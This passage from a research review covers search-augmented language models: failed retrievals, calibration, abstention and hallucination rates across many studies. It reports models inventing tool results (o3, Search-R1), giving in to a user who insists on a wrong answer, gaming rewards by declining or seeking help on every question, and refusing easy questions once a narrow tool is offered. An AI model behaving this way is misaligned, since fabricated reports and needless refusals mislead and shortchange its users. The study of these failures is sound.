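Removing the instruction to rely on the tool's result lowered the overall rate only to 10.2%. Requiring the model to write a status line, either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", before its answer worked best, reducing the number of dishonest replies from 97 to 6 out of 688. Telling the model to check the result, without giving it a way to report failure, reduced the rate to 6.5%. The status line also helped when the researchers added it to the standard instructions of three software packages for building agents. With CrewAI's instructions, for example, the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on systems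 held out for this test.

Every tool result in the test was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. The test therefore couldn't measure how often the status line makes the model reject good data, which a developer would want to know before relying on it. The scoring also depended on a second Gemini model, which the researchers checked against a human on only 30 replies. Three other models did show the same general pattern, and the smaller ones fabricated more often.

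### When a search finds nothing

An error message works well when software can detect the error. Failed searches are harder to detect, because a search engine usually returns its closest matches even if none of them contains the answer. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested in October 2026 what models do when the search tool refuses to return results.

The experiment used 557 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The articles that answered them were removed from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, and any other passage containing the answer was filtered out, so a right answer could come only from the model's memory. The normal search tool showed the model the closest remaining passages. The refusing tool showed it a short message saying that the search had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information.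 A third condition kept the normal tool but told the model to answer "unknown" if the results didn't support an answer.

The table averages the two sets of questions. In the attempts missing from the last three columns, the model gave no answer at all.

| Model | Declined, normal tool | Declined, normal tool with instruction | Declined, refusing tool | Right from memory, refusing tool | Wrong, refusing tool |
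|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 11% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 33% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 45% | 47% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | not tested | 1% | 5% | 94% |

The Qwen models nearly always declined to answer once the tool refused. With the normal tool, they had mostly given wrong answers instead. Across all the models, 65% of such answers copied words from an irrelevant passage, so they had a source, but it didn't support them.

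Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues trained to search, kept searching and then answered anyway. In 72% of the cases where it was wrong, its written reasoning reported a finding it had never seen. After four refusals in a row, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." This is true of the Laertes in Shakespeare's *Hamlet*, so the model may have remembered the fact and misreported its source.

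This resembles the "it had to be you" effect, but the cause is probably different. Search-R1's training never rewarded it for answering "unknown", and its search engine always returned passages. The model often had the chance to learn that a phrase like "I found out" comes before an answer, but it had little reason to learn that the phrase should depend on a real result. The behavior is also the opposite of what Fisher and colleagues found in people, who, after searching the internet, credited themselves with knowledge that was online.

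Sonnet and Opus also answered from memory, but much more accurately. When the tool refused, about half of Opus's answers were right, and the true share may be higher because the automatic scoring marked some right answers wrong. A user who expects every answer to come from a document would want to know that these came from memory. The researchers scored only the final answer, so their figures don't measure how often the models disclosed that they were relying on memory.

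The instruction to answer "unknown" reduced Opus's right answers from 41% to 26% of attempts, but its wrong answers only from 51% to 47%. Opus may have followed the instruction when it detected that it was relying on memory, but not when it mistook an irrelevant passage for evidence. This pattern isn't general, since the same instruction removed more wrong answers than right ones from Sonnet.

The wording of the refusal mattered for the models that followed it. The two Qwen models and Haiku together declined 80% of the time after a bare code meaning "no result" and 84% after the explanatory message. Adding a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" raised this to 93%, mostly because of Haiku. When the passages were included after a warning that they might be irrelevant, the models declined only 29% of the time, compared with 24% with the normal tool. Apparently the models couldn't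 ignore the passages despite the warning.

In all these tests, the researchers knew which questions had no answer in the index and set the tool to refuse on exactly those. A real tool would have to identify them itself. When Chandradevan and colleagues used a simple predictor based on how well the passages matched the query, the tool refused at least once on only 16% to 37% of the unanswerable questions, and Qwen3-8B declined just 26% of them. Using a language model to judge the passages identified more of the unanswerable questions, and Qwen3-8B then declined 55%. But it also caused refusals on about three in ten of the questions that the index could answer. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on those answerable questions hardly changed, while that of Haiku, a stronger model that had been getting more of them right, fell from 54% to 45% on HotpotQA.

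## How access to search changes confidence and refusals

Fisher and colleagues found that people who have just searched the internet overrate what they know. A language model with a search tool might make a similar mistake. The tool could change how confident the model is and how often it declines to answer, even on questions where the search added nothing.

### Confidence in wrong answers

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested the small model Qwen2.5-3B in three settings: answering from memory, with a prompt that let it use a tool, and after reinforcement learning had taught it to use the tool. For factual questions, the tool was search, and training followed the Search-R1 method. For competition mathematics (AIME and MATH-500), it was a code interpreter, which runs short programs the model writes and returns the output or an error message.

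The table gives the model's average stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three settings.

| Questions | Tool | From memory | Tool offered in the prompt | After training with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
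| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A crash clearly shows that something is wrong with a program, but a failed search usually looks like a successful one because it still returns passages that share words with the question, which the model can mistake for evidence. The researchers also suggest that the model becomes more confident just because it has searched.

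These figures cover only questions that the model still got wrong after search training. They exclude questions that search helped it get right, where more confidence would be justified. Confidence can therefore rise on the remaining errors even as calibration improves overall. On Natural Questions, confidence in wrong answers rose by seven percentage points, but accuracy rose from 15.5% to 43.1%.

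*DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested the larger Qwen2.5-7B, which could search both before and after training. Training raised its average accuracy on eight sets of questions from 14% to 37% and lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.633 to 0.518. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have risen from about 77% to 89%, a smaller rise than in its accuracy. Its AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.55, so its confidence became a slightly worse guide to which answers were right.

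The contrast between search and code is also less clear than it looks. The model never used both tools on the same questions, and its confidence on mathematics started at about 97%, so it had little room to rise. When the prompt merely offered a tool, confidence was between 90% and 92% on all five question sets, so the prompt may have had this effect regardless of the tool. Confidence differed clearly between the two tools only after training, and the training methods came from different projects.

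Other experiments support parts of the explanation. Qwen3-8B declined far more unanswerable questions when Chandradevan and colleagues' search tool reported finding nothing, so explicit feedback clearly matters. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two 8B models a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two other passages. Adding irrelevant passages raised the models' confidence. Adding passages that contradicted the right one left confidence about the same but increased calibration error by 32% in one model and 35% in the other, which suggests that misleading text can make a model wrong without making it less sure.

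Clear feedback doesn't prevent overconfidence either. Even after training with the code interpreter, the 3B model had an ECE of 0.69 on AIME 2024. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), models reviewed finished attempts at 100 programming tasks. They predicted an average success rate of 73% for a GPT model's attempts, but the actual rate was 35%. The reviewers couldn't see test results, so this doesn't directly test feedback from running code.

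### Calibration of larger search agents

A result from one 3B model may not apply to commercial models, which search far better. Recent calibration figures are available for two sets of hard search questions. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) has 830 questions on a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) ran newer models on it in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*. In *LoHoSearch*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 544 harder questions in which each clue fits many possible answers, and let models search the live web.

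| Model | BrowseComp-Plus accuracy | Calibration error | LoHoSearch accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 15.7% | 34.7% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.8% | 10.2% | 10.3% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4% | 7.0% | 16.0% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.1% | 15.5% | 10.0% | 48% |

All four models were much worse calibrated on the harder questions. Opus 4.7 was less confident on them, but its accuracy fell much further than its confidence. Its figures imply an average confidence of at least 60% on BrowseComp-Plus and at most about 45% on LoHoSearch. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a calibration error of 72% on LoHoSearch, with an accuracy of 13%.

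Small differences between reported calibration errors mean little. Zhao and colleagues note that some models didn't always state a confidence. For runs of OpenAI's o3 with the same basic search engine, *BrowseComp-Plus* reports a calibration error of 12.6%. Hsu and colleagues rescored the released runs with their own grader and got 39.1%, although their accuracy figure was nearly the same.

Better search can lower a model's calibration error without improving its judgment, because a model that always claims to be nearly certain has a lower calibration error when it is right more often. With a better search engine, GPT-4.1's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 15% to 35% and its calibration error fell from 69% to 55%.

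Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found similarly constant confidence in a newer model. He asked models 41 finance questions, three times each, about a folder of documents. When the folder held only relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of at least 90% and got 83% of them right. When irrelevant documents were mixed in, it still gave nearly all its answers at least 90% confidence, and those answers averaged 98% confidence and 81% accuracy. Claude Fable 5's answers in the same range averaged 94% confidence and 89% accuracy. The automatic grader marked some right answers wrong, so the true gaps between confidence and accuracy are probably smaller.

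These tests measured how well calibrated search agents are, but none compared the same model with and without search, so they don't show how search affected calibration. The effect probably depends on the task. In *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting, search helped with questions on the economy and sport but was often neutral or harmful on politics and science. *TimeSeek* also cites earlier work in which search improved calibration on general questions.

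### A reward that puts every right answer above every wrong one

Xuan and colleagues added a confidence term to Search-R1's reward to reduce overconfidence. They started with the Brier-based reward that Damani and colleagues had used without search. Under that reward, an answer given with 0% confidence scores zero whether it is right or wrong, so a model can avoid any penalty by giving a wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence in it.

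Their alternative, the margin-separated calibration reward (MSCR), removes this overlap. If $q$ is the stated confidence, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are positive weights that the developer chooses, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left(1 - (1-q)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A right answer earns at least one point, however unsure the model is, and a wrong answer earns at most zero. Higher confidence increases the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one.

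This matters most on hard questions. Under the Brier-based reward, an honest model with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average. Raising that probability from 5% to 10% adds less than 0.01 points, so training only weakly encourages the model to try. Under MSCR with both weights equal to $\beta$, the model earns $p + \beta p^2$ on average, and the same improvement adds more than 0.05 points.

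With equal weights, MSCR is just the Brier-based reward with a larger payment for being right. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it becomes

$$R = (1+\beta)\,y - \beta\,(q-y)^2$$

A model gets the highest expected reward by stating its true confidence when $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are equal, but not when they differ. If $\beta_2$ is twice $\beta_1$, a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by stating 43%.

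Xuan and colleagues also tried cutting the Brier penalty to a third of its size, which separates right answers from wrong ones too. The table shows results on SimpleQA Verified, which was not used in training.

| Reward | 3B accuracy | 3B ECE | 7B accuracy | 7B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only (Search-R1) | 34.8% | 0.610 | 40.7% | 0.441 |
| Brier-based, full penalty | 21.2% | 0.027 | 24.4% | 0.050 |
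| Brier-based, one-third penalty | 35.8% | 0.203 | 40.5% | 0.177 |
| MSCR | 36.6% | 0.192 | 40.9% | 0.150 |

The full Brier penalty gave the best calibration but made both models much less accurate. With this penalty, the 3B model's AUROC was 0.98, perhaps because wrong answers are easy to identify when the model has made no real attempt at the question. MSCR cut calibration error by about two-thirds and kept accuracy, but its advantage over the one-third penalty was small. It also raised the 3B model's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.76, so it did more than lower confidence uniformly.

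The MSCR model's confidence percentages may not be very informative, though. The 3B model's ECE and Brier score were almost identical (0.192 and 0.191), which happens when a model nearly always states either 0% or 100%. It seems to have learned only to sort its answers into sure and unsure.

Xu and colleagues got a different result when they compared these rewards on Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over eight sets of questions, MSCR lowered accuracy from 37.0% to 33.5% and had an ECE of 0.300. The full Brier-based reward kept accuracy at 36.7% and had an ECE of 0.188. Xu and colleagues were promoting a third method of their own, and they used the base version of the model, while Xuan and colleagues used the version trained to follow instructions. Still, the Brier-based reward evidently doesn't always make accuracy collapse.

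Xu and colleagues also found that calibration depends on when the model states its confidence. They asked for it right after the last search and again after the answer. The earlier figure was better calibrated in all four models they tested, although the later one sometimes ranked answers slightly better. Changing the model's activations where it stated the earlier figure shifted the later one about five times as much as changing them at the end of the answer. The model seems to form its confidence after reading the search results and then mostly repeat it.

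### Fewer refusals on unanswerable questions

Overconfidence does the most harm on questions that have no answer. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models decline less often when they receive retrieved text. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable and matched to the other half in length and subject. They ran nine models with and without a Wikipedia search tool, and counted a reply as declining if it expressed uncertainty or asked for clarification.

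With search, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8% (a relative increase of 24.0%), but the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7% (a relative decrease of 12.8%).

Much of that loss came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate of correct refusals fell from 61% to 28%. The average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. The last column of the table excludes Hermes3-3B.

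| Why the question has no answer | Example | Declined without search | Declined with search | Change for the other eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows yet | Who won the 2030 World Cup? | 65.0% | 60.4% | +0.4 points |
| It assumes something false | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 69.6% | 60.7% | −3.8 points |
| It lacks a necessary detail | What is the capital of Georgia? | 27.7% | 22.0% | −4.0 points |

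Correct refusals fell most in relative terms, by about a fifth, on questions that lack a detail. For example, a question about the capital of Georgia could mean the country or the American state. A search readily finds a capital for either, so the model gets an answer without identifying the ambiguity. On questions about unknown facts, the eight other models didn't get worse.

Whether models declined to answer was closely related to the balance of evidence in the search results. The six models in this analysis declined 16% to 20% of the time when every relevant document seemed to support an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when every relevant document indicated that the question had no answer. But people seldom write pages about what nobody knows, so only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents indicated that a question had no answer.

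This comparison doesn't prove that contrary evidence causes refusals, because questions already debunked online may also be easier to recognize as faulty. When Xie and colleagues added ten contrary documents per question to the collection, correct refusals rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. The search engine may have ranked the new documents too low for the models to see many of them.

The models declined to answer about as often with a noisy collection of web text that excluded Wikipedia (50.1%) as with up-to-date Wikipedia (50.2%). Noise alone therefore doesn't explain why they decline less often with search. They declined least with live web search (46.5%), which also gave the most right answers, so plausible results may be a greater danger than poor ones.

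Telling the models that they could decline raised the rate of correct refusals from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions only slightly, from 71.4% to 69.9%. Giving examples of good refusals raised the rate of correct refusals to 63.4%.

### Unneeded tools

A tool can also make models decline to answer too often. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, gave six models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. Without tools, the models answered 98.2% correctly. The researchers then offered a tool on the same subject that couldn't answer the question, such as one that looks up the current distance to a planet. Accuracy fell to 63.5%.

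| Model | Right without the tool | Right with the unneeded tool | Used the tool | Right with the tool and an added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
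| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rarely used the tool, so useless tool calls can't explain most of its errors. Without a weather tool, it correctly named the anemometer as the instrument that measures wind speed. With the tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information, apparently treating the tool as a limit on what it could answer.

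Llama probably had a different problem. It called the tool on most questions, and even when the question was one the tool was meant for, it answered correctly only 35% of the time. This suggests it generally had difficulty turning tool results into answers.

The instruction Paturi and colleagues added explained that tools are optional and don't limit which questions the model may answer. It raised Llama's accuracy by 45.6 percentage points and the average across the six models to 88.0%. But GPT-OSS 20B then used the tool on 72% of the questions that needed it, down from 94%, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 85% to 80%.

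These were narrow lookup tools, which are more likely than a general search engine to suggest that some subjects are off limits. The models are also older, and two of the six were barely affected. But the result matters for measuring a model's memory, because a refusal with a tool available doesn't show that the model lacks the answer.

### Correcting an earlier wrong answer

Search should be most useful when a model's memory is wrong, but only if the model gives up its first answer. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, collected wrong closed-book answers from four open models on BrowseComp-Plus. They returned each wrong answer to the model that gave it, then supplied passages that included the right answer. In one version, the model had stated the wrong answer confidently earlier in the conversation. In another, the user claimed to be certain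 of it and asked the model to confirm it.

| Model | Right with no earlier answer shown | Right after its own confident answer | Right when the user insists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 93.7% | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.9% | 92.9% | 82.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 73.2% | 57.2% | 40.3% |

Three of the models nearly always corrected their own confident errors once they had the evidence. Nemotron repeated its wrong answer 27.5% of the time, and 49.1% when the user insisted on that answer.

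Correction was much less reliable when the models had to find the evidence themselves. Pagadala and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 and Nemotron as search agents on about 25 questions each, and in some runs placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first results. The agents opened a page with the decisive passage in only 36% to 46% of those runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the conversation raised accuracy by 51 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron, compared with supplying an unhelpful passage. Even then, in 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and never gave an answer.

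The wording of the earlier answer also changed how often models declined when the supplied passages were on the right subject but didn't contain the answer. Seeing its own confident answer lowered Gemma's rate of declining by 32 percentage points. Of the 383 questions Gemma had declined without an earlier answer, it gave the earlier, wrong answer to 160 after seeing it. When a user insisted on the earlier answer, the rate of declining rose by 41 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 21 for Qwen3.5. Nemotron almost never declined under any wording.

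The insisting version changed both the speaker and the request, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. In some of the extra refusals, the model may only have said that it couldn't confirm the claim, which the scoring counted as declining to answer.

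## Whether honesty with search carries over to answering without it

A model can be accurate and honest with search even if its closed-book calibration is poor. If software runs a search on every question, the model only has to read the results correctly and say when they don't contain the answer. A model could also identify exactly which facts it remembers and still misreport what it reads on a web page.

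This logical point doesn't settle what happens in practice. Training a model to report failed searches might also make it more likely to acknowledge gaps in its memory. A model that has learned when to search might, without search, decline the questions it would have looked up.

### Four combinations

A model could be trustworthy only with search, only without it, in both settings, or in neither. OpenAI's 2025 models include examples of three of these four combinations.

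OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did badly in both settings. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the tests and risks of a newer model, describes an experiment in which o3 got questions that required a tool such as web browsing, but the tools were disabled or returned error codes. In 61% of its replies, o3 was deceptive, meaning that it misrepresented its reasoning or actions, for example by inventing information that the tool had never returned. On SimpleQA without web access, it got 54% of the questions right and 46% wrong, so it almost never declined to answer.

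GPT-5 was far more honest when its tools were broken, but only slightly more cautious when it had no tools. OpenAI had trained it on impossible tasks, including some with broken tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. Its deception rate in the broken-tool test was 11%, but without tools it still got 40% of the SimpleQA questions wrong.

| SimpleQA without web access | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong answers as a share of all questions it didn't get right |
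|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5 mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |

GPT-5's honesty improved most in situations like those it had trained on. Its training had included tasks with missing images, and when OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, the deception rate was 9% for GPT-5 and 87% for o3. The difference was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a set of vague, flawed or unanswerable questions, where GPT-5 declined 53% of the questions it should have declined and o3 44%.

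GPT-5 mini is the best candidate for a model that does well both with search and without it. Per hundred SimpleQA questions, it gave about two fewer right answers than the older o4-mini and 49 fewer wrong ones. If the two models know roughly the same amount, GPT-5 mini answered about 92% of the questions it knew and 34% of those it didn't, for a d′ of about 1.8. In Kale's tests, it was also good at picking out the questions it could answer without searching. OpenAI's published results for broken tools cover only GPT-5 and o3, so it is less clear how honest GPT-5 mini is when a search fails.

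Hermes3-3B is an example of the remaining combination, cautious only without search. In Xie and colleagues' study, it declined to answer most of the unanswerable questions when it relied on memory, but fewer than a third when it could search.

### The same models with browsing on and off

GPT-5's long answers suggest that OpenAI improved its honesty without tools as well as with them, although its SimpleQA results might suggest an improvement only with tools. For the long answers, OpenAI used LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about concepts or about specific people, places and other objects, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. A copy of o3 with web access listed and checked the claims in each answer. The table combines the figures from two charts in OpenAI's system card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

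| Share of claims that were wrong | GPT-5, browsing off | GPT-5, browsing on | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 in every row, with or without browsing. This doesn't show that honesty carried over from one setting to the other, because OpenAI trained GPT-5 to browse well and, separately, to make fewer errors from memory. OpenAI says it did both because ChatGPT has browsing on by default but many developers use its models without it.

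The o3 columns show that testing a model only with search can hide how poorly it remembers some topics. With browsing on, o3's error rates for concepts and biographies were only about one percentage point apart, but with browsing off, the biography rate was four times the concept rate.

GPT-5's errors fell a lot in long answers but only a little on SimpleQA, even though both tests can measure memory alone. The likely reason is that a model writing a biography chooses which facts to include. If it is unsure of a birth date, it can write about the person's career instead, and the omission doesn't count against it. When a SimpleQA question asks for the birth date, the model has to give one or admit that it can't.

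Leaving things out may also explain why the older GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, did well without browsing. It got 0.9% of claims about concepts and 1.1% of claims about objects wrong, slightly fewer than GPT-5. The charts can't confirm this explanation because they don't give the number of claims per answer. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that, on real ChatGPT prompts with browsing on, GPT-5 averaged 7.2 correct claims per response and o3 averaged 7.7. Major errors appeared in 4.8% of GPT-5's responses and 22.0% of o3's, so in that test GPT-5 wasn't more accurate just because it wrote less.

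Tasks that require exact details are harder from memory. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* quotes a report in *Nature* about scholarly citations. Without internet access, GPT-5 made half as many errors as GPT-4o, but it still got 39% of its citations wrong.

### MASH: counting searches as refusals

OpenAI's results can't show whether learning to search teaches a model about its own memory. Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2026) tested this directly in *MASH* (Modeling Abstention via Selective Help-seeking). They reasoned that a model penalized for each search should search only when its memory isn't good enough, so its searches would show where its memory has gaps. If a developer later removes search, every attempt to search can count as "I don't know".

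Like OTC, MASH gives no reward for a wrong answer and reduces the reward for a right one if the model searched more than it had to. Gul and colleagues compared three ways of reducing the reward: OTC's, a strict version of OTC's, and an exponential one.

If a model attempts a question several times and gets it right at least once without searching, a correct answer that used one search earns 0.90 points under OTC's discount. The same answer earns 0.5 or 0.8 under the exponential discount, depending on the question set, and nothing under the strict discount. If the model is never right without searching but is right after one search, that search was necessary, and the answer earns the full point under all three discounts.

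OTC models often learned to search exactly once regardless of the question, so Gul and colleagues added a warm start before the reinforcement learning. They took 1,000 training questions and randomly assigned each one zero, one or two searches. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, then answered each question using exactly that number. The model in training, Qwen2.5-3B, learned to imitate these examples.

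The examples contained no information about what the small model knew. A different model wrote them, the number of searches was random, and 35% of the answers were wrong. They were meant to get the small model to try different numbers of searches, so that training could reward whichever number worked. Without the warm start, the strict discount led the model to stop searching altogether on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

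The table shows the results with search available.

| Method | Natural Questions: right | Searches | HotpotQA: right | Searches | 2WikiMultiHopQA: right | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without search | 26.0% | 0 | 26.5% | 0 | 9.2% | 0 |
| Search-R1 | 57.3% | 1.00 | 56.3% | 3.00 | 45.4% | 2.98 |
| OTC | 58.9% | 1.00 | 44.8% | 0.81 | 39.6% | 1.57 |
| MASH, OTC's discount | 59.8% | 1.00 | 55.4% | 1.14 | 46.0% | 1.60 |
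| MASH, strict discount | 56.4% | 0.64 | 53.3% | 1.10 | 46.2% | 1.64 |

With the strict discount, MASH came close to Search-R1's accuracy while making roughly half as many searches or fewer on the harder sets. On Natural Questions, it answered 36% of the questions from memory and got 57% of those right. A model trained without search got only 26% of the full set right, so MASH was selecting questions it was more likely to answer correctly.

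For the abstention test, Gul and colleagues took search away and stopped the model whenever it tried to search. They compared MASH with methods that train or prompt a model to decline. The strongest of these was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies. If the original model could answer a question, DPO taught it to prefer the right answer to "I abstain". If it couldn't, DPO taught it the reverse. Alignment for Honesty fine-tuned the model on one reply per question, either the right answer or "I abstain". Unlike MASH, these methods need information about which questions the model can answer.

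The last two columns of the table cover only the questions that the original model always got wrong or always got right in repeated attempts.

| Natural Questions, no search | Right, out of all questions | Right, when it answered | Declined, memory always wrong | Declined, memory always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASH, strict discount | 20.9% | 57.4% | 85% | 19% |
| MASH, OTC's discount | 0.1% | 53.6% | 100% | 100% |
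| DPO | 22.3% | 56.2% | 85% | 13% |
| Alignment for Honesty | 21.7% | 43.3% | 68% | 20% |
| Prompting with five examples | 23.4% | 42.5% | 60% | 16% |

The strict version of MASH did almost as well as DPO, although nobody had trained it to decline. On these clear-cut questions, its d′ was about 1.9 and DPO's was about 2.1. Both figures would be lower if they included questions that the model sometimes gets right.

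The two MASH rows are also the clearest evidence that accuracy with search doesn't imply self-knowledge. The two models had the same warm start and differed only in the discount. The one with OTC's discount was more accurate with search, at 59.8%, but it searched on almost every question, so its searches gave no information about its memory.

A direct penalty for errors did worse than any of these. Gul and colleagues trained another copy of the model, giving it one point for a right answer, zero for declining and minus one for a wrong answer, much like the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend for tests. Within 25 training steps, it declined every question. A model that is right about a quarter of the time loses points by answering everything, and the easiest way to improve its score is to decline everything.

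### What the MASH result establishes

With search available, MASH answered 36.4% of Natural Questions from memory and got 57.4% of those right, or 20.9% of all questions. Its scores in the abstention test were the same, and the HotpotQA figures also match. The model was evidently making the same decisions in both settings, and the software counted its searches as abstentions in the abstention test. This shows that the decision to search contains information about the model's memory, but not that the model would decline to answer if it knew it had no search tool. The model also never had to state its confidence.

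Counting every search as a refusal also confuses the decision to search with the decision not to answer. Under the rule given earlier, a model whose memory is 80% reliable should often search if it can but answer if it can't. Gul and colleagues prove that the best policy under their reward is to rely on memory only when its chance of being right exceeds the best reward available from searching. That reward depends on the search engine and the discount as well as the model's memory. With a better search engine, the model would search more and so appear to know less.

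Gul and colleagues also tried a helper that always supplied the right answer. Within 50 training steps, every model had learned to ask for help on every question, even though it would have received more reward for answering the questions it knew. Its requests then gave no information about what it remembered. The researchers conclude that the search engine's unreliability was crucial to the method's success, at least with current training algorithms. If so, better search engines could make this kind of training less useful for teaching a model when to decline.

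The comparison with DPO also has a weakness. On HotpotQA, 60% of MASH's answers were correct, compared with 53% of DPO's, but MASH answered only 29% of the questions and DPO about 37%. DPO had learned to treat a question as answerable even if the original model got it right in only about one attempt in ten. A stricter standard for labeling questions as answerable would probably have made DPO's answers more accurate. MASH also declined 31% of the HotpotQA questions that the original model always got right, compared with 12% for DPO.

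After training on HotpotQA alone, MASH still separated known from unknown questions on two unfamiliar datasets, though it declined more questions than it needed to. On Natural Questions, it declined 80% of the questions the original model always got wrong, but also 28% of those the original model always got right. DPO declined 77% of the first group and 9% of the second.

Gul and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, and MASH remained competitive with DPO. But these models and the original 3B model are all small, and all the questions have short answers. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the 3B model had little relevant knowledge, about two-thirds of the answers it gave were wrong.

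### High accuracy and frequent wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* is the most up-to-date closed-book comparison of current commercial models. The original version, described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. Another model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

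If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of replies in those four groups, the hallucination rate is

$$\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined to answer. In its SimpleQA results, OpenAI uses the same term for the share of wrong answers among all questions. GPT-5's SimpleQA rate is 40% by OpenAI's definition and would be 89% by Jackson and colleagues' definition.

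The distinction matters because a model that answers many questions correctly can have a high hallucination rate and still make few errors overall. In a June 2026 Hacker News thread, a user compared Claude Opus 4.8 with GLM-5.2. Opus had the higher hallucination rate, 36% against 28%, but it also answered 47% of the questions correctly, against 25% for GLM-5.2. Both models were therefore wrong on about a fifth of all questions.

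The table shows the same calculation for other models. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, removed the easiest questions for version 1.1 in October 2026, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong, out of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% |
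| GPT-5.5 | original | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | original | 47% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | original | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | original | 16% | 22% | 26% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but made more than four times as many errors. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score of any model, 54, because it declined most of the questions it would have got wrong. GPT-5's rate of 81% shows that it usually guessed even when the prompt said to answer only if confident, so the lack of such an instruction wasn't the only reason it guessed on SimpleQA.

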